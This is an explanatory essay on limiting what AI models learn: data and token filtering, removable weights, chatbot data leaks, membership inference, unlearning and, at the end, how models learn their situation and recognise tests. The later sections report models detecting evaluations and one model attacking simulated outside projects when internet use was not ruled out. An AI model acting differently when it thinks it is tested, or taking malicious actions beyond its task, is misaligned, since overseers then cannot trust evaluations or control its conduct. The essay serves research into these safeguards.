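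The researchers call this resistance rather than robustness, since the model would eventually learn the subject from enough good text. Their 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this "is not a very large amount", and that more computing would cost an attacker little. They expect good data to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and papers, which are a harmless substitute for the real subject, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

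The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use the missing information when it is provided in context. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions they wrote based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the context included the right abstract.

In 2025 the team played down this problem in a footnote, arguing that someone with a search tool could find the same passage without a model. Kyle O'Brien, who led the training work, now considers this a mistake. O'Brien (2026) says that the argument suited the chatbots of 2025, which mostly passed on what they found, but that even people who can program get enormous help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. An agent that can use a document to carry out a project helps much more than a chatbot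 that can only summarise it, so this problem matters more as models improve.

A safeguard called circuit breaking partly closes the gap. It trains a finished model so that its internal states scramble when it starts to process a forbidden subject, even if the subject comes from the context. Filtering and circuit breaking together did better than either alone, because each made up for a weakness in the other. But O'Brien and colleagues found no combination that withstood an attacker who could both train the model further and supply text on the subject.

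The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous-subject papers with errors, then mixed these versions into the final phase of training. This had no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that text full of biological vocabulary, even when wrong, made the models better at guessing.

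Filtering also seems to work better for limiting what a model knows than for changing how it behaves. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both sets of results. It is also relevant to proposals to filter out text about AI, which are meant to affect both a model's knowledge and its behaviour.

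### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards a whole page, even if only one sentence is on the forbidden subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published in early 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford remove individual tokens instead. In one example, an article about growing vegetables in water briefly mentions food poisoning. Their filter removes the words about illness, and the model learns from the rest.

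The researchers trained models too small to know anything dangerous, so they used medicine as the forbidden subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. A classifier marks each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides, because "virus" can refer to a disease or to a computer program. The developer can then let the model read the marked tokens without training it to predict them, or replace them with a blank placeholder so that the model never sees them. The placeholder removes more medical knowledge but leaves gaps in the text.

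For the same reduction in medical knowledge, removing tokens from the training data harmed the models' knowledge of biology less than removing documents. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects less related to medicine. They often answered ordinary health questions with fluent nonsense, such as one model's claim that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

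Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters to see how model size changed the effect of filtering. At the largest size, they calculated that an unfiltered model would need only about 1/30 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as a model trained with document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 to match one trained with token filtering using placeholders. By this measure, both kinds of filtering became more effective as models got larger.

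Larger filtered models still knew more medicine than smaller ones, but they improved with size much more slowly than unfiltered models. A developer that wants to keep its model below a fixed level of danger needs to know that level as well as the ratio. Larger models also needed less further training, relative to their original training, to catch up on the missing subject. This weakness grew much faster in models that had undergone unlearning instead of filtering.

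Rathi and Radford found that token filtering helped a model learn which questions to refuse, contrary to the common worry that an ignorant model cannot recognise dangerous ones. After some training on refusals, the model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. This is probably because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. By contrast, the model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

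The classifier looks for words about medicine, but those aren't always the words that teach a model to reason about it. A chemistry lesson could help a model understand drugs without mentioning one. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend with size might reverse. A much larger model could learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its context. Their biggest model is about a quarter the size of O'Brien's, so neither study can rule this out.

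### Removable weights

A developer can keep text on a restricted subject in the training data and try to confine what the model learns from it to a part that is easy to remove. In gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer reserves some of the weights before training. Only those weights change when the model trains on a document about the restricted subject. After training, the developer sets them to zero, which should remove the knowledge.

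Gradient routing could help when the labels are imperfect. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as it would from any other. With gradient routing, the weights reserved for the subject already handle it, so an unlabeled document may still mostly change those weights. In late 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version by removing biology from a small model trained on the English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, their method removed biology with less damage to other subjects than filtering did.

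Removing weights could also give a developer two models from one training run, a complete one for vetted biologists and a reduced one for everyone else, while filtering produces only the reduced one. But removing weights has the same weaknesses as filtering. The reduced model can still read about the subject in its context, and it might infer some of the missing facts from the general science it keeps. The published tests also used small models, in which knowledge may be easier to confine.

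### The dispute over scale

The main public evidence against filtering comes from Anthropic, which also published one of the favourable studies. In 2026 a researcher there who works on preventing misuse explained why the company had not relied on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about weapons had fairly small effects on what the models could do. Broader filters gave mixed results, and an effective one would probably have removed so much chemistry and biology that the models became much less useful to scientists. The researcher also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research with search tools. Anthropic preferred to check conversations with classifiers, which it can update when somebody finds a way around them.

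O'Brien replied that this account left out the details needed to judge it. It omitted how far harmless knowledge of neighbouring subjects had fallen, whether the filter was a simple keyword list or had several stages, and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed text with harmless text on similar subjects, which had prevented most of the damage in O'Brien's own work. It also left unclear whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether the company had run the experiments at full scale or extrapolated from simpler ones.

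These are reasonable questions, and without answers nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether filtering failed or only a particular filter did. But the two sides also measured different things, so both findings can be correct. O'Brien's team showed that a small model can do badly on a quiz about a subject. Anthropic wanted assurance that a leading model with search tools could not give serious practical help, which is a much harder standard to meet.

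Other critics think filtering must fail for any sufficiently capable model, because the model could work out the missing knowledge from the science left in its training data. One reader commented under O'Brien's summary of the study that a model so easily kept ignorant "just isn't a very smart model".

The objection is strong for facts a model can derive but weaker for results obtained only by trial and error in a laboratory. Rathi and Radford point out that an advanced model would need to reason at length about a subject it had not learned, which would give a monitoring system much more to detect. This helps only a company that runs the model on its own servers.

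To settle the matter, a developer would have to train pairs of models, one with the filter and one without, at several sizes up to that of a leading model. If the gap between filtered and unfiltered models kept widening with size, the critics would be wrong about the sizes tested. If it narrowed, the developer would still have to find out whether the larger models had inferred the missing knowledge or learned it from documents that the filter missed. Deliberately leaving different amounts of forbidden text in the data would help distinguish these explanations. The tests would need to include practical tasks as well as quizzes, and cover harmless subjects close to the forbidden one.

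No published study has done this. O'Brien said that EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to do it but lacked the computing power, and that they hoped to start in the second half of 2026.

The closest evidence concerns hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it describes as its most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). It is more than 400 times the size of O'Brien's models. Moonshot says it rivals the best American models at programming (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

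Moonshot removed data related to cybersecurity from both the training text and the exercises on which the model practised by trial and error. The model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The failure rate doubled, but the model still did better than its predecessor. O'Brien considers the result "pretty weak".

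This is a poor result for filtering at scale, but it does not settle whether filtering works for biology. Finding flaws in software is closely related to writing software, and Moonshot wanted the model to stay good at writing it. A model can also practise hacking on a computer, which it cannot do with laboratory work. The comparison covers only one size of model and does not separate the effect of removing text from that of removing exercises.

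The loss of general ability from filtering might also depend on a model's size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text, not text on a particular subject, when good text is scarce. It concludes that for language models "no filter can be the best filter", and earlier work that it cites found that heavy filtering makes less sense as developers use more computing power. If the same applies to filtering by subject, large models would lose more general ability than O'Brien's small models did.

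O'Brien has become more pessimistic about open-weight models since the original study, and worries that it "painted a too rosy picture". O'Brien now expects heavy filtering to work only temporarily, because "it won't hold up as model capabilities improve". O'Brien thinks developers that publish weights need methods that stop a model both from learning a subject later and from reasoning about it in context, and that finding them is a scientific problem companies cannot solve just by scaling up known techniques.

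### Models that read DNA

Some models train on genetic sequences instead of language, which makes a forbidden category much easier to recognise. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. Genome databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so the developers did not need a classifier to identify these viruses.

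The exclusion worked in the developers' tests. Evo 2 predicted the missing viruses' sequences poorly, and was about as good as chance at judging how mutations affect proteins from human viruses. In 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale had similarly removed viral proteins and certain toxins from the training data of its open protein model, ESM3.

Sequences are also harder to infer than many scientific facts. A virus's genome is largely the product of evolutionary accidents, so a model could not derive it from physics or chemistry. But related organisms provide clues, and later research found that further training could restore part of what Evo 2 lacked. Viral genomes are widely available in public databases, so leaving them out of one model's training data does not stop people from using them with another model.

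In 2026 Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues proposed in the journal *Science* that governments control some biological data. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels are modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Most biological data would stay open to everyone, and the strictest controls would apply to a small amount of data that could teach a model what makes a virus more dangerous to people. Researchers could still use restricted data, but they would have to show who they were and work under tighter security at the higher levels.

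Keeping new laboratory measurements in a secure database would restrict information earlier than a training filter does. A filter depends on every developer choosing to use it, whereas a secure database withholds the measurements from all developers at once. The proposal is therefore most promising for unpublished experiments. It would be much less useful for data that people have already copied around the world, and somebody would have to decide which new results are dangerous before anyone knows what a model could learn from them.

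## Can anyone check that a restriction was kept, or undo a breach?

Forbidden documents are usually rare, which makes them hard to filter out even with an accurate classifier. Suppose a developer has 400 million documents, of which 0.1%, or 400,000, contain forbidden material. Its classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted documents.

| | Forbidden | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
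| Removed | 396,000 | 3,996,000 | 4,392,000 |
| Kept | 4,000 | 395,604,000 | 395,608,000 |

The filter misses 4,000 forbidden documents and deletes about 4 million harmless ones. Only 9% of what it removes was forbidden, because there are 999 harmless documents for every forbidden one and the filter wrongly deletes 1% of the harmless ones.

The developer could run a second filter on everything the first one flags, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with their keyword list and classifier. If both filters have the same error rates and their mistakes are unrelated, the number of harmless documents lost falls to about 40,000, but the number of forbidden documents missed roughly doubles, to about 8,000. In practice the mistakes overlap, since a classifier may well wrongly flag the same virology lecture that sets off a keyword list.

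An auditor would have trouble finding the 4,000 documents that the single filter missed. They make up about one in 99,000 of the documents kept, so an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have a 90% chance of finding none. A 95% chance of finding at least one would require reading about 300,000. The auditor must also recognise a forbidden document when reading it, and might not, just as the hospital annotators overlooked identifiers in patients' notes.

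### Staff and public chatbots

Rules on what staff may type into a chatbot work only if staff follow them, and surveys suggest that many don't. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, reports a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to TechInformed, the survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Of the employees who used AI at work, 48% admitted uploading company information, such as sales or customer data, to a public AI tool. About a third did so at least sometimes.

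Where employers had banned generative AI, 67% of employees reported breaking the rules, compared with 56% where a policy guided the use of AI and 33% where there was no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that outright bans may therefore be ineffective. But employees who obeyed a ban would have stopped using AI and dropped out of the group that answered, which weakens the comparison. Employers with a lot of sensitive data are also probably more likely to impose a ban, and only 6% of employees reported one.

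Patient data gets into chatbots too. Kotzki, Massonnet Turner and colleagues surveyed students at a French university for *Health Professional Students’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements* (2026). Of the 204 who had used generative AI on a placement, 48 had at least once entered information that identified a patient. Almost half had entered real medical content that they believed was anonymous, though the re-identification experiments give some reason to doubt that belief. Only 8.5% of the students invited took part, so the true rates could be quite different. Of those who answered, 87% considered breaches of confidentiality a risk, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the disclosures.

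In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, blocked ChatGPT for its employees, but Gottumukkala had requested special access soon after arriving, according to Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*. Public TV reports that the files were unclassified but marked "for official use only". An upload like this would probably now also breach ISOO's March 2026 notice.

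CISA replied that Gottumukkala had permission for "short-term and limited" use, with the department's controls in place. So whether he broke a rule depends on the terms of that permission. Senator Chuck Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the agency for all records of those terms. CISA said that Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, according to IBTimes UK's *DHS investigates Head of US Cyber Defence Agency Gottumukkala After Uploading Sensitive*, but Public TV reports that monitoring systems detected the uploads in August. If both are right, the alerts came weeks after the uploads. In February the department moved him to another post, amid wider doubts about his qualifications, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026).

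Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the Australian agency that runs a home resilience programme in New South Wales put a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows into ChatGPT. NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* confirms that the spreadsheet held personal information on 2,031 people, including some health information. The agency announced the breach in October, more than six months after the upload, according to GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025). The agency has found no sign of the data online, but that is little evidence of what remains on the AI company's servers.

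The Dutch data protection authority has also received more reports of breaches from workplace chatbots, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*. One came from the city of Eindhoven, whose staff had put residents' and colleagues' data into public tools. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, blames ignorance and convenience, and says the scope of the Eindhoven leak is unclear.

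Monitoring software can catch a file with a marking or a column of birth dates, but it will probably miss a summary typed from memory. The New South Wales agency now also limits how much data staff can download, which doesn't depend on recognising the data later. AI companies are badly placed to enforce such rules for their customers because they often know little about who is typing. That is why Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans in June 2026.

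### Testing for a single record

If someone suspects that a developer trained a model on forbidden records, the training data would settle the matter, but outsiders rarely get to see it. Membership inference tries to answer the question from the model alone, by testing whether a particular record was in its training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the record. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, the model's average error, or loss, is

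L(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Training lowers a model's loss on the text it trains on, so the tester guesses that *x* was in the training data if L(*x*) is below some threshold. But predictable text can also have a low loss. A routine note saying that a patient's heart and lungs are normal would get a low loss from any medical model. Better versions of the test therefore compare the model's loss on the record with the losses of models that did not train on it.

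In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried several such attacks on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, so they could check the answers. In most settings the attacks barely beat random guessing. The researchers give two main reasons. Large models usually see each document only once or a few times among billions, so one document leaves little trace. It is also hard to distinguish documents in the data from those outside it, because a news article that the developer left out may share most of its phrases with articles that it kept.

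Some earlier attacks seemed to work well because the documents in the training data and those outside it came from different periods. If all the documents outside the training data are newer, an attack can score highly just by telling old text from new.

Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested a much stronger attack in 2025. They trained many reference models, some with a given document and some without it, and compared how the two groups handled it. The attack did better than guessing, which scores an AUC of 50, but stayed below 70 under realistic conditions. An outside auditor also could not afford to train the reference models for a leading system.

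Jie Zhang and colleagues raised a more basic problem in 2024. Anyone who accuses a developer needs to know how often the test gives a false positive. Measuring that would require the same model trained without the record, which the accuser does not have. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because a test that misses most of the documents a model did train on cannot show that a developer kept a restriction.

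### Canary strings

A random marker avoids much of this difficulty. People who write tests for AI models often put a canary string in their files. This is a long random identifier, accompanied by a request that developers keep any document containing it out of training. Developers who want to comply can search for the string and remove every file that contains it. The best-known canary string is the one in BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks from 2022.

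The string also works as a tracer, because a model without web access that reproduces it must have been trained on it. The string is arbitrary, so a model cannot infer it from anything else. A standard random identifier has 122 random bits, so a blind guess would be right about once in 5 × 10³⁶ attempts.

OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had got into the training data by mistake, and left the test out of its results. Users later got the base version of GPT-4 to recite the BIG-bench string, and others reported the same of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The request to exclude these documents therefore did not keep the string out, even though the documents were labelled and honouring the request would have taken almost no effort.

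Reciting the string does not prove that a model trained on the test questions, since people also quote the string in articles and forum posts. Failure to recite it is even weaker evidence that the model did not train on them. The string may have appeared too few times in the training data for the model to memorise it, a developer might delete the string and keep the questions, and copies of the questions circulate without it.

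A data owner can turn the idea into a statistical test. A hospital could generate 1,000 random strings, choose one at random to place in its records, and keep the other 999 secret. If a developer never trained on the records, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model predicts the chosen string best. The hospital therefore knows how often the test would wrongly accuse a developer, which it cannot learn from ordinary membership inference. But it has to plant the string before the records leave the hospital, and a developer that cleans its data may remove it.

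### Patients in a clinical model

A model can also reveal its training data by repeating it. In 2021 Eric Lehman and colleagues trained BERT on hospital notes, then tried to recover patients' names and conditions from it with simple probes. They got almost nothing useful. A newer and much larger model leaked more patient information. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of American family doctors, with the identifiers left in.

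The team then asked the model to write a note about a particular patient, varying how much it was told. At the lowest level, it got only what an acquaintance might know: age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children. At a higher level, it got the details in an appointment reminder (the patient's name and birth date, the date of the visit, the doctor and the location). With those details, 95.9% of the model's outputs contained a passage of at least 30 tokens copied from the patient's own records. The copied text came from 2.8 different notes on average, so details of one appointment could lead the model to reproduce text from several others.

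Ronaghi and colleagues also checked whether the outputs revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses. They compared patients in the training data with similar patients who were not in it, to tell whether the model had memorized the diagnoses or inferred them. If it had only been inferring them from age and sex, it would have done equally well on both groups.

| What the model was told | Average AUC, patients in the training data | Advantage over similar patients outside it |
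|---|---|---|
| Public facts | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| Public facts and name | 56.8 | 2.0 |
| Public facts, name and some medicines | 59.3 | 2.4 |
| Appointment details | 73.9 | 22.3 |

The model performed close to chance when given only public facts, whether or not it had been trained on the patient's notes. Training made a large difference when the model was given appointment details, with the AUC reaching 91 for abortion and 82 for HIV. These scores count only outputs that mentioned the relevant diagnosis.

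When the model attributed an abortion to a patient, it was right 98% of the time. But about half of the patients in that test had a record of one, compared with 7.8% of everyone in the training data. If 7.8% of the tested patients had such a record and the model's error rates stayed the same, its attributions would be right about 80% of the time. That would still be a serious breach for those patients.

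Counting copied text alone would overstate the harm. With appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens were template phrases, such as a list of symptoms the patient did not have, and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes. But doctors often copy old notes into new ones, and Ronaghi and colleagues think this repetition probably helps the model memorise the sensitive parts.

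The experiment was close to a worst case. The model was trained on the notes three times, every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and nobody had trained the finished model to withhold private details. The result shows that such leaks can happen, but not how common they are. A thorough audit needs the notes, knowledge of which patients were in the training data, and a comparison group. The researchers had all three, but a patient who suspects that a company trained on their records has none of them.

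### Summaries and proofs

EU and California law now require developers to publish some information about their training data. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of what it trained on. The duty began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market by then. On the Commission's template, the provider lists the main public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, and states whether it used licensed data or its users' data. It gives the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

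California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. A developer must describe the sources of its datasets, say whether they contain personal information, and explain whether it cleaned or modified them and why. At the end of 2025, xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

These summaries can expose a developer that openly used a forbidden source, and regulators can act on a false statement. But a list of web domains cannot show that 4,000 documents about weapons were left out, and neither law requires the developer to hand over the data for an outside check.

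In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to make such a check possible, called proof of training data. The developer first commits to its data and the order of training by publishing a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. During training, it saves copies of the weights at regular intervals. A verifier later picks some intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next with the declared data, and checks that the weights come out nearly the same. The verifier can also test whether a saved copy predicts the declared text unusually well, as a model briefly does just after training on it. If it doesn't, the developer probably used something else.

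Checking a sample can easily miss a small violation. Suppose a training run has 10,000 intervals and the developer used hidden text in ten of them. A verifier who repeats 100 intervals at random has only about a 10% chance of picking one of the ten. To have a 95% chance, the verifier would need to repeat about 2,600 intervals, more than a quarter of a very expensive training run.

The verifier also needs to see the data, which companies guard closely. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the underlying data, could in principle remove that need. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced such proofs for the training of an image model with ten million parameters, which took about 15 minutes of computing per training step. Leading language models are many thousands of times larger. Even a perfect proof would show only which documents the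 developer used, so somebody would still have to judge whether any of them were forbidden.

### Deleting, retraining and unlearning

If forbidden material reached only the model's context, the remedy is to delete the stored conversation. Grassley asked CISA whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing Gottumukkala's files. Even an immediate request might not have worked, because from May to September 2025 a court order in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit required OpenAI to keep consumer conversations that users had deleted.

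If the material reached the weights, the surest remedy is to delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required this several times. In 2019 it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy data taken from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2022 an FTC settlement required the company behind a weight-loss app to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete images from its stores' face recognition system and the models developed from them.

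These orders removed both the data and the benefit of breaking the rules, which a fine might not do. But the models were specialised and fairly cheap to replace. Deleting a general-purpose model because of one unlawful dataset would take it away from everyone who uses it, so regulators would probably hesitate. An order also cannot recall weights that other people have already downloaded, and a second model trained on the first one's answers may have learned some of the same information.

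Retraining without the forbidden data lets the developer keep the product but takes nearly as much work as building it again. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described a way to reduce that work. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, so with 20 parts the work falls to about a twentieth. But each small model learns from much less data, and a group of them is usually worse than one large model trained on everything. Developers of leading language models do not train them this way.

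Unlearning is the cheapest option. The developer trains the finished model a little more to make it worse at the forbidden material while keeping it good at everything else. The model then usually fails questions on the subject, but the training may have only suppressed its answers without removing the knowledge.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this in 2024. They used unlearning to try to remove a set of facts from a model, then retrained it on some of those facts and asked it about the others. They chose facts that do not reveal one another, such as different people's birthdays, so the model could not infer the others from the ones it was retrained on. It recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the others, so they must still have been in the weights.

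Unlearning can even be undone by accident. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it takes up less memory. Unlearning changes the weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and rounding can erase those changes. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that unlearned models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and that heavy rounding raised this to 83%.

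A 2025 method comes closer to real removal. Bruce Lee and colleagues first applied unlearning to a model, then trained a partly or wholly reset model to imitate the first model's answers. The new model learns the behavior in those answers but mostly does not acquire the knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed. In tests on small models, the method resisted later attempts to restore the knowledge about as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It took 60–80% as much computing as retraining, so it lost most of the savings that make unlearning attractive.

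## How do models learn about their own situation?

A model's knowledge of its own situation is harder to filter out than its knowledge of weapons. A filter can look for documents about weapons, but much of what a model knows about its situation comes from deliberate teaching, the instructions at the start of a conversation, and clues in the task.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own situation. It includes knowing that it is an AI model, which model it is and who made it, how developers train such models, today's date, which tools and permissions it has, and whether the current task is a test. Training can store facts about what the model is in its weights, because those facts don't change while the model is in use. The date, the tools and whether the task is a test can change between conversations while the weights stay fixed, so the model has to read or infer them from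 its context.

### Where each part comes from

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives. People wrote most of its training data, so if asked about its childhood, it may well describe one. It has learned a lot about language models, but little in its training data indicates that it is one. Developers teach it this in fine-tuning, using example conversations in which the assistant answers as an AI.

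A model learns its name and maker from the same examples or from the system prompt, the instructions that a developer puts in the context before the user's first message. Without either, it can pick up the wrong name from the web. In December 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 often told users that it was ChatGPT, probably because its training data contained many ChatGPT conversations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. The model can therefore learn which of the two it is running as only from the context.

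Pretraining data includes many papers, news stories and forum posts about how companies train and test AI. Most of what people write about a model appears after its release, so the model learns more about its predecessors than about itself. For example, Fable 5.1's knowledge ends in June 2026, but Anthropic didn't publish its system card until 1 September.

Models also learn about their situation during fine-tuning. Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in a document that it calls a constitution. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed", as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). A model that learns this rule also learns that people test it.

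In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and a program rewards good attempts. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader during this practice when the prompt had not. The model mentioned one in most of the longer coding tasks from the start, and the rate hardly rose afterwards, so the behaviour probably came from earlier training. In tasks that taught safety and honesty, the rate was about 5% by the end.

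A model can't get the current date from its weights, so Anthropic's published system prompts for its chat app include it. A model that isn't given the date can sometimes work it out from a file's timestamp or a search result. Otherwise it has to guess from its training data, and it tends to guess too early because people keep writing about any given month for years, so the data contains relatively little about the most recent months.

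A developer normally lists the available tools in the model's context, with a short description of each. The model may discover other limits only when it tries to open a file and gets an error message.

Testers rarely tell a model that it is being tested, so it has to infer this. It may recognise a published test question from its training data. The scenario may also look artificial, with an invented company, an unusually tidy set of files, or a password left where a dishonest assistant could misuse it. Anthropic acknowledges that flaws in its sandboxes, the sealed-off computers it uses for testing, can reveal the test to the model.

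### Why developers teach it

An assistant that lacked this knowledge would be less useful and less honest. Suppose the nurse from the earlier example asks whether a patient's vaccination is overdue. The assistant needs to know today's date and whether it can open the patient's record or see only what the nurse pasted. It should also warn the nurse if the vaccination schedule may have changed since the assistant's training data ended. A model that does not know these limits is likely to make something up.

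People also have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to an AI. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make this clear unless it is obvious, and a model that took itself for a person could not answer truthfully if asked.

Telling a model what it is allowed to do can also make it safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking simulated outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500.

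### Quizzes about the self

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions in seven groups. Some covered facts about the model, such as whether it has a body or which company made it. Others covered whether it could influence something in the world, or how it would process a given sentence. The model also had to recognise its own writing, say whether a passage came from a test or from real use, and follow instructions that depended on its identity, such as answering one way if it was a language model and another way if it was not. The last group required answers that a writer imitating human text would be unlikely to produce.

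The researchers tested 16 models, and all of them beat random guessing, which would score a little over 25%. Claude 3 Opus did best, with about 50%. The researchers set the ceiling at roughly 90%, based partly on answers from people who responded as if they were the model.

Models fine-tuned as assistants scored higher than the same models after pretraining alone, although their general knowledge was no better. This is good evidence that models learn much of what they know about themselves from fine-tuning. The scores are now dated, since Claude 3 Opus is several generations old.

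### Sorting tests from real use

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues with introducing the term "evaluation awareness" for the part of situational awareness that involves telling a test from real use. Needham's team collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, drawing on public tests, real conversations and AI agents at work. They asked models to estimate how likely each one was to be a test.

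The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 83, where guessing would score 50. People reached 92 on the same task. Both did better on agents' work than on ordinary chats. The models could also often identify what a test was meant to measure.

A more recent benchmark, *EvalDetectBench* (2026), tested 12 models on the same kind of question, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leading models again performed well above chance, and four open-weight models scored between 78 and 81. These scores are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones because the transcripts were different.

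The models differed in which clues they relied on. GDPval, a test built from realistic professional tasks, often contains signs that somebody will grade the work. Opus and Gemini tended to treat those signs as decisive, whereas GPT-5.4 more often discounted them and relied on the task itself.

Larger models appear to be better at telling tests from real use. In 2025 Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to make this distinction from the models' internal states, and the signal grew with model size along a fairly regular curve. But a probe can succeed by detecting the format of a test question, and a model may carry information about whether it is being tested without using it. The largest leading models are also far bigger than the ones in the study.

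Sorting transcripts as tests or non-tests is easier than recognising a test in practice, because the question raises the possibility of a test and tests make up much of the sample. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 of a model's conversations is a test, and a clue appears in 80% of tests and 10% of other conversations. By Bayes' rule, the clue multiplies the odds of a test by 8, from 1:999 to 8:999, so the probability is still under 1%.

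If a scenario's bizarre details appear in one in ten tests but only one in a million ordinary conversations, they multiply the odds that the conversation is a test by 100,000, and the probability rises to about 99%. Tests of extreme misbehaviour are therefore the easiest to recognise. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), describes three families of scenarios that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame a person for financial crimes. In all three, Haiku often commented that it was in a test, and Anthropic chose not to report the full results because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in a real emergency.

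### Spoken awareness and internal signs

Sometimes a model tells the tester directly that it thinks it is being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." More often, such comments appear in the chain of thought, the reasoning that current models write before they answer. Developers use another model to search this text for statements that the task may be a test. Researchers call these statements verbalised evaluation awareness.

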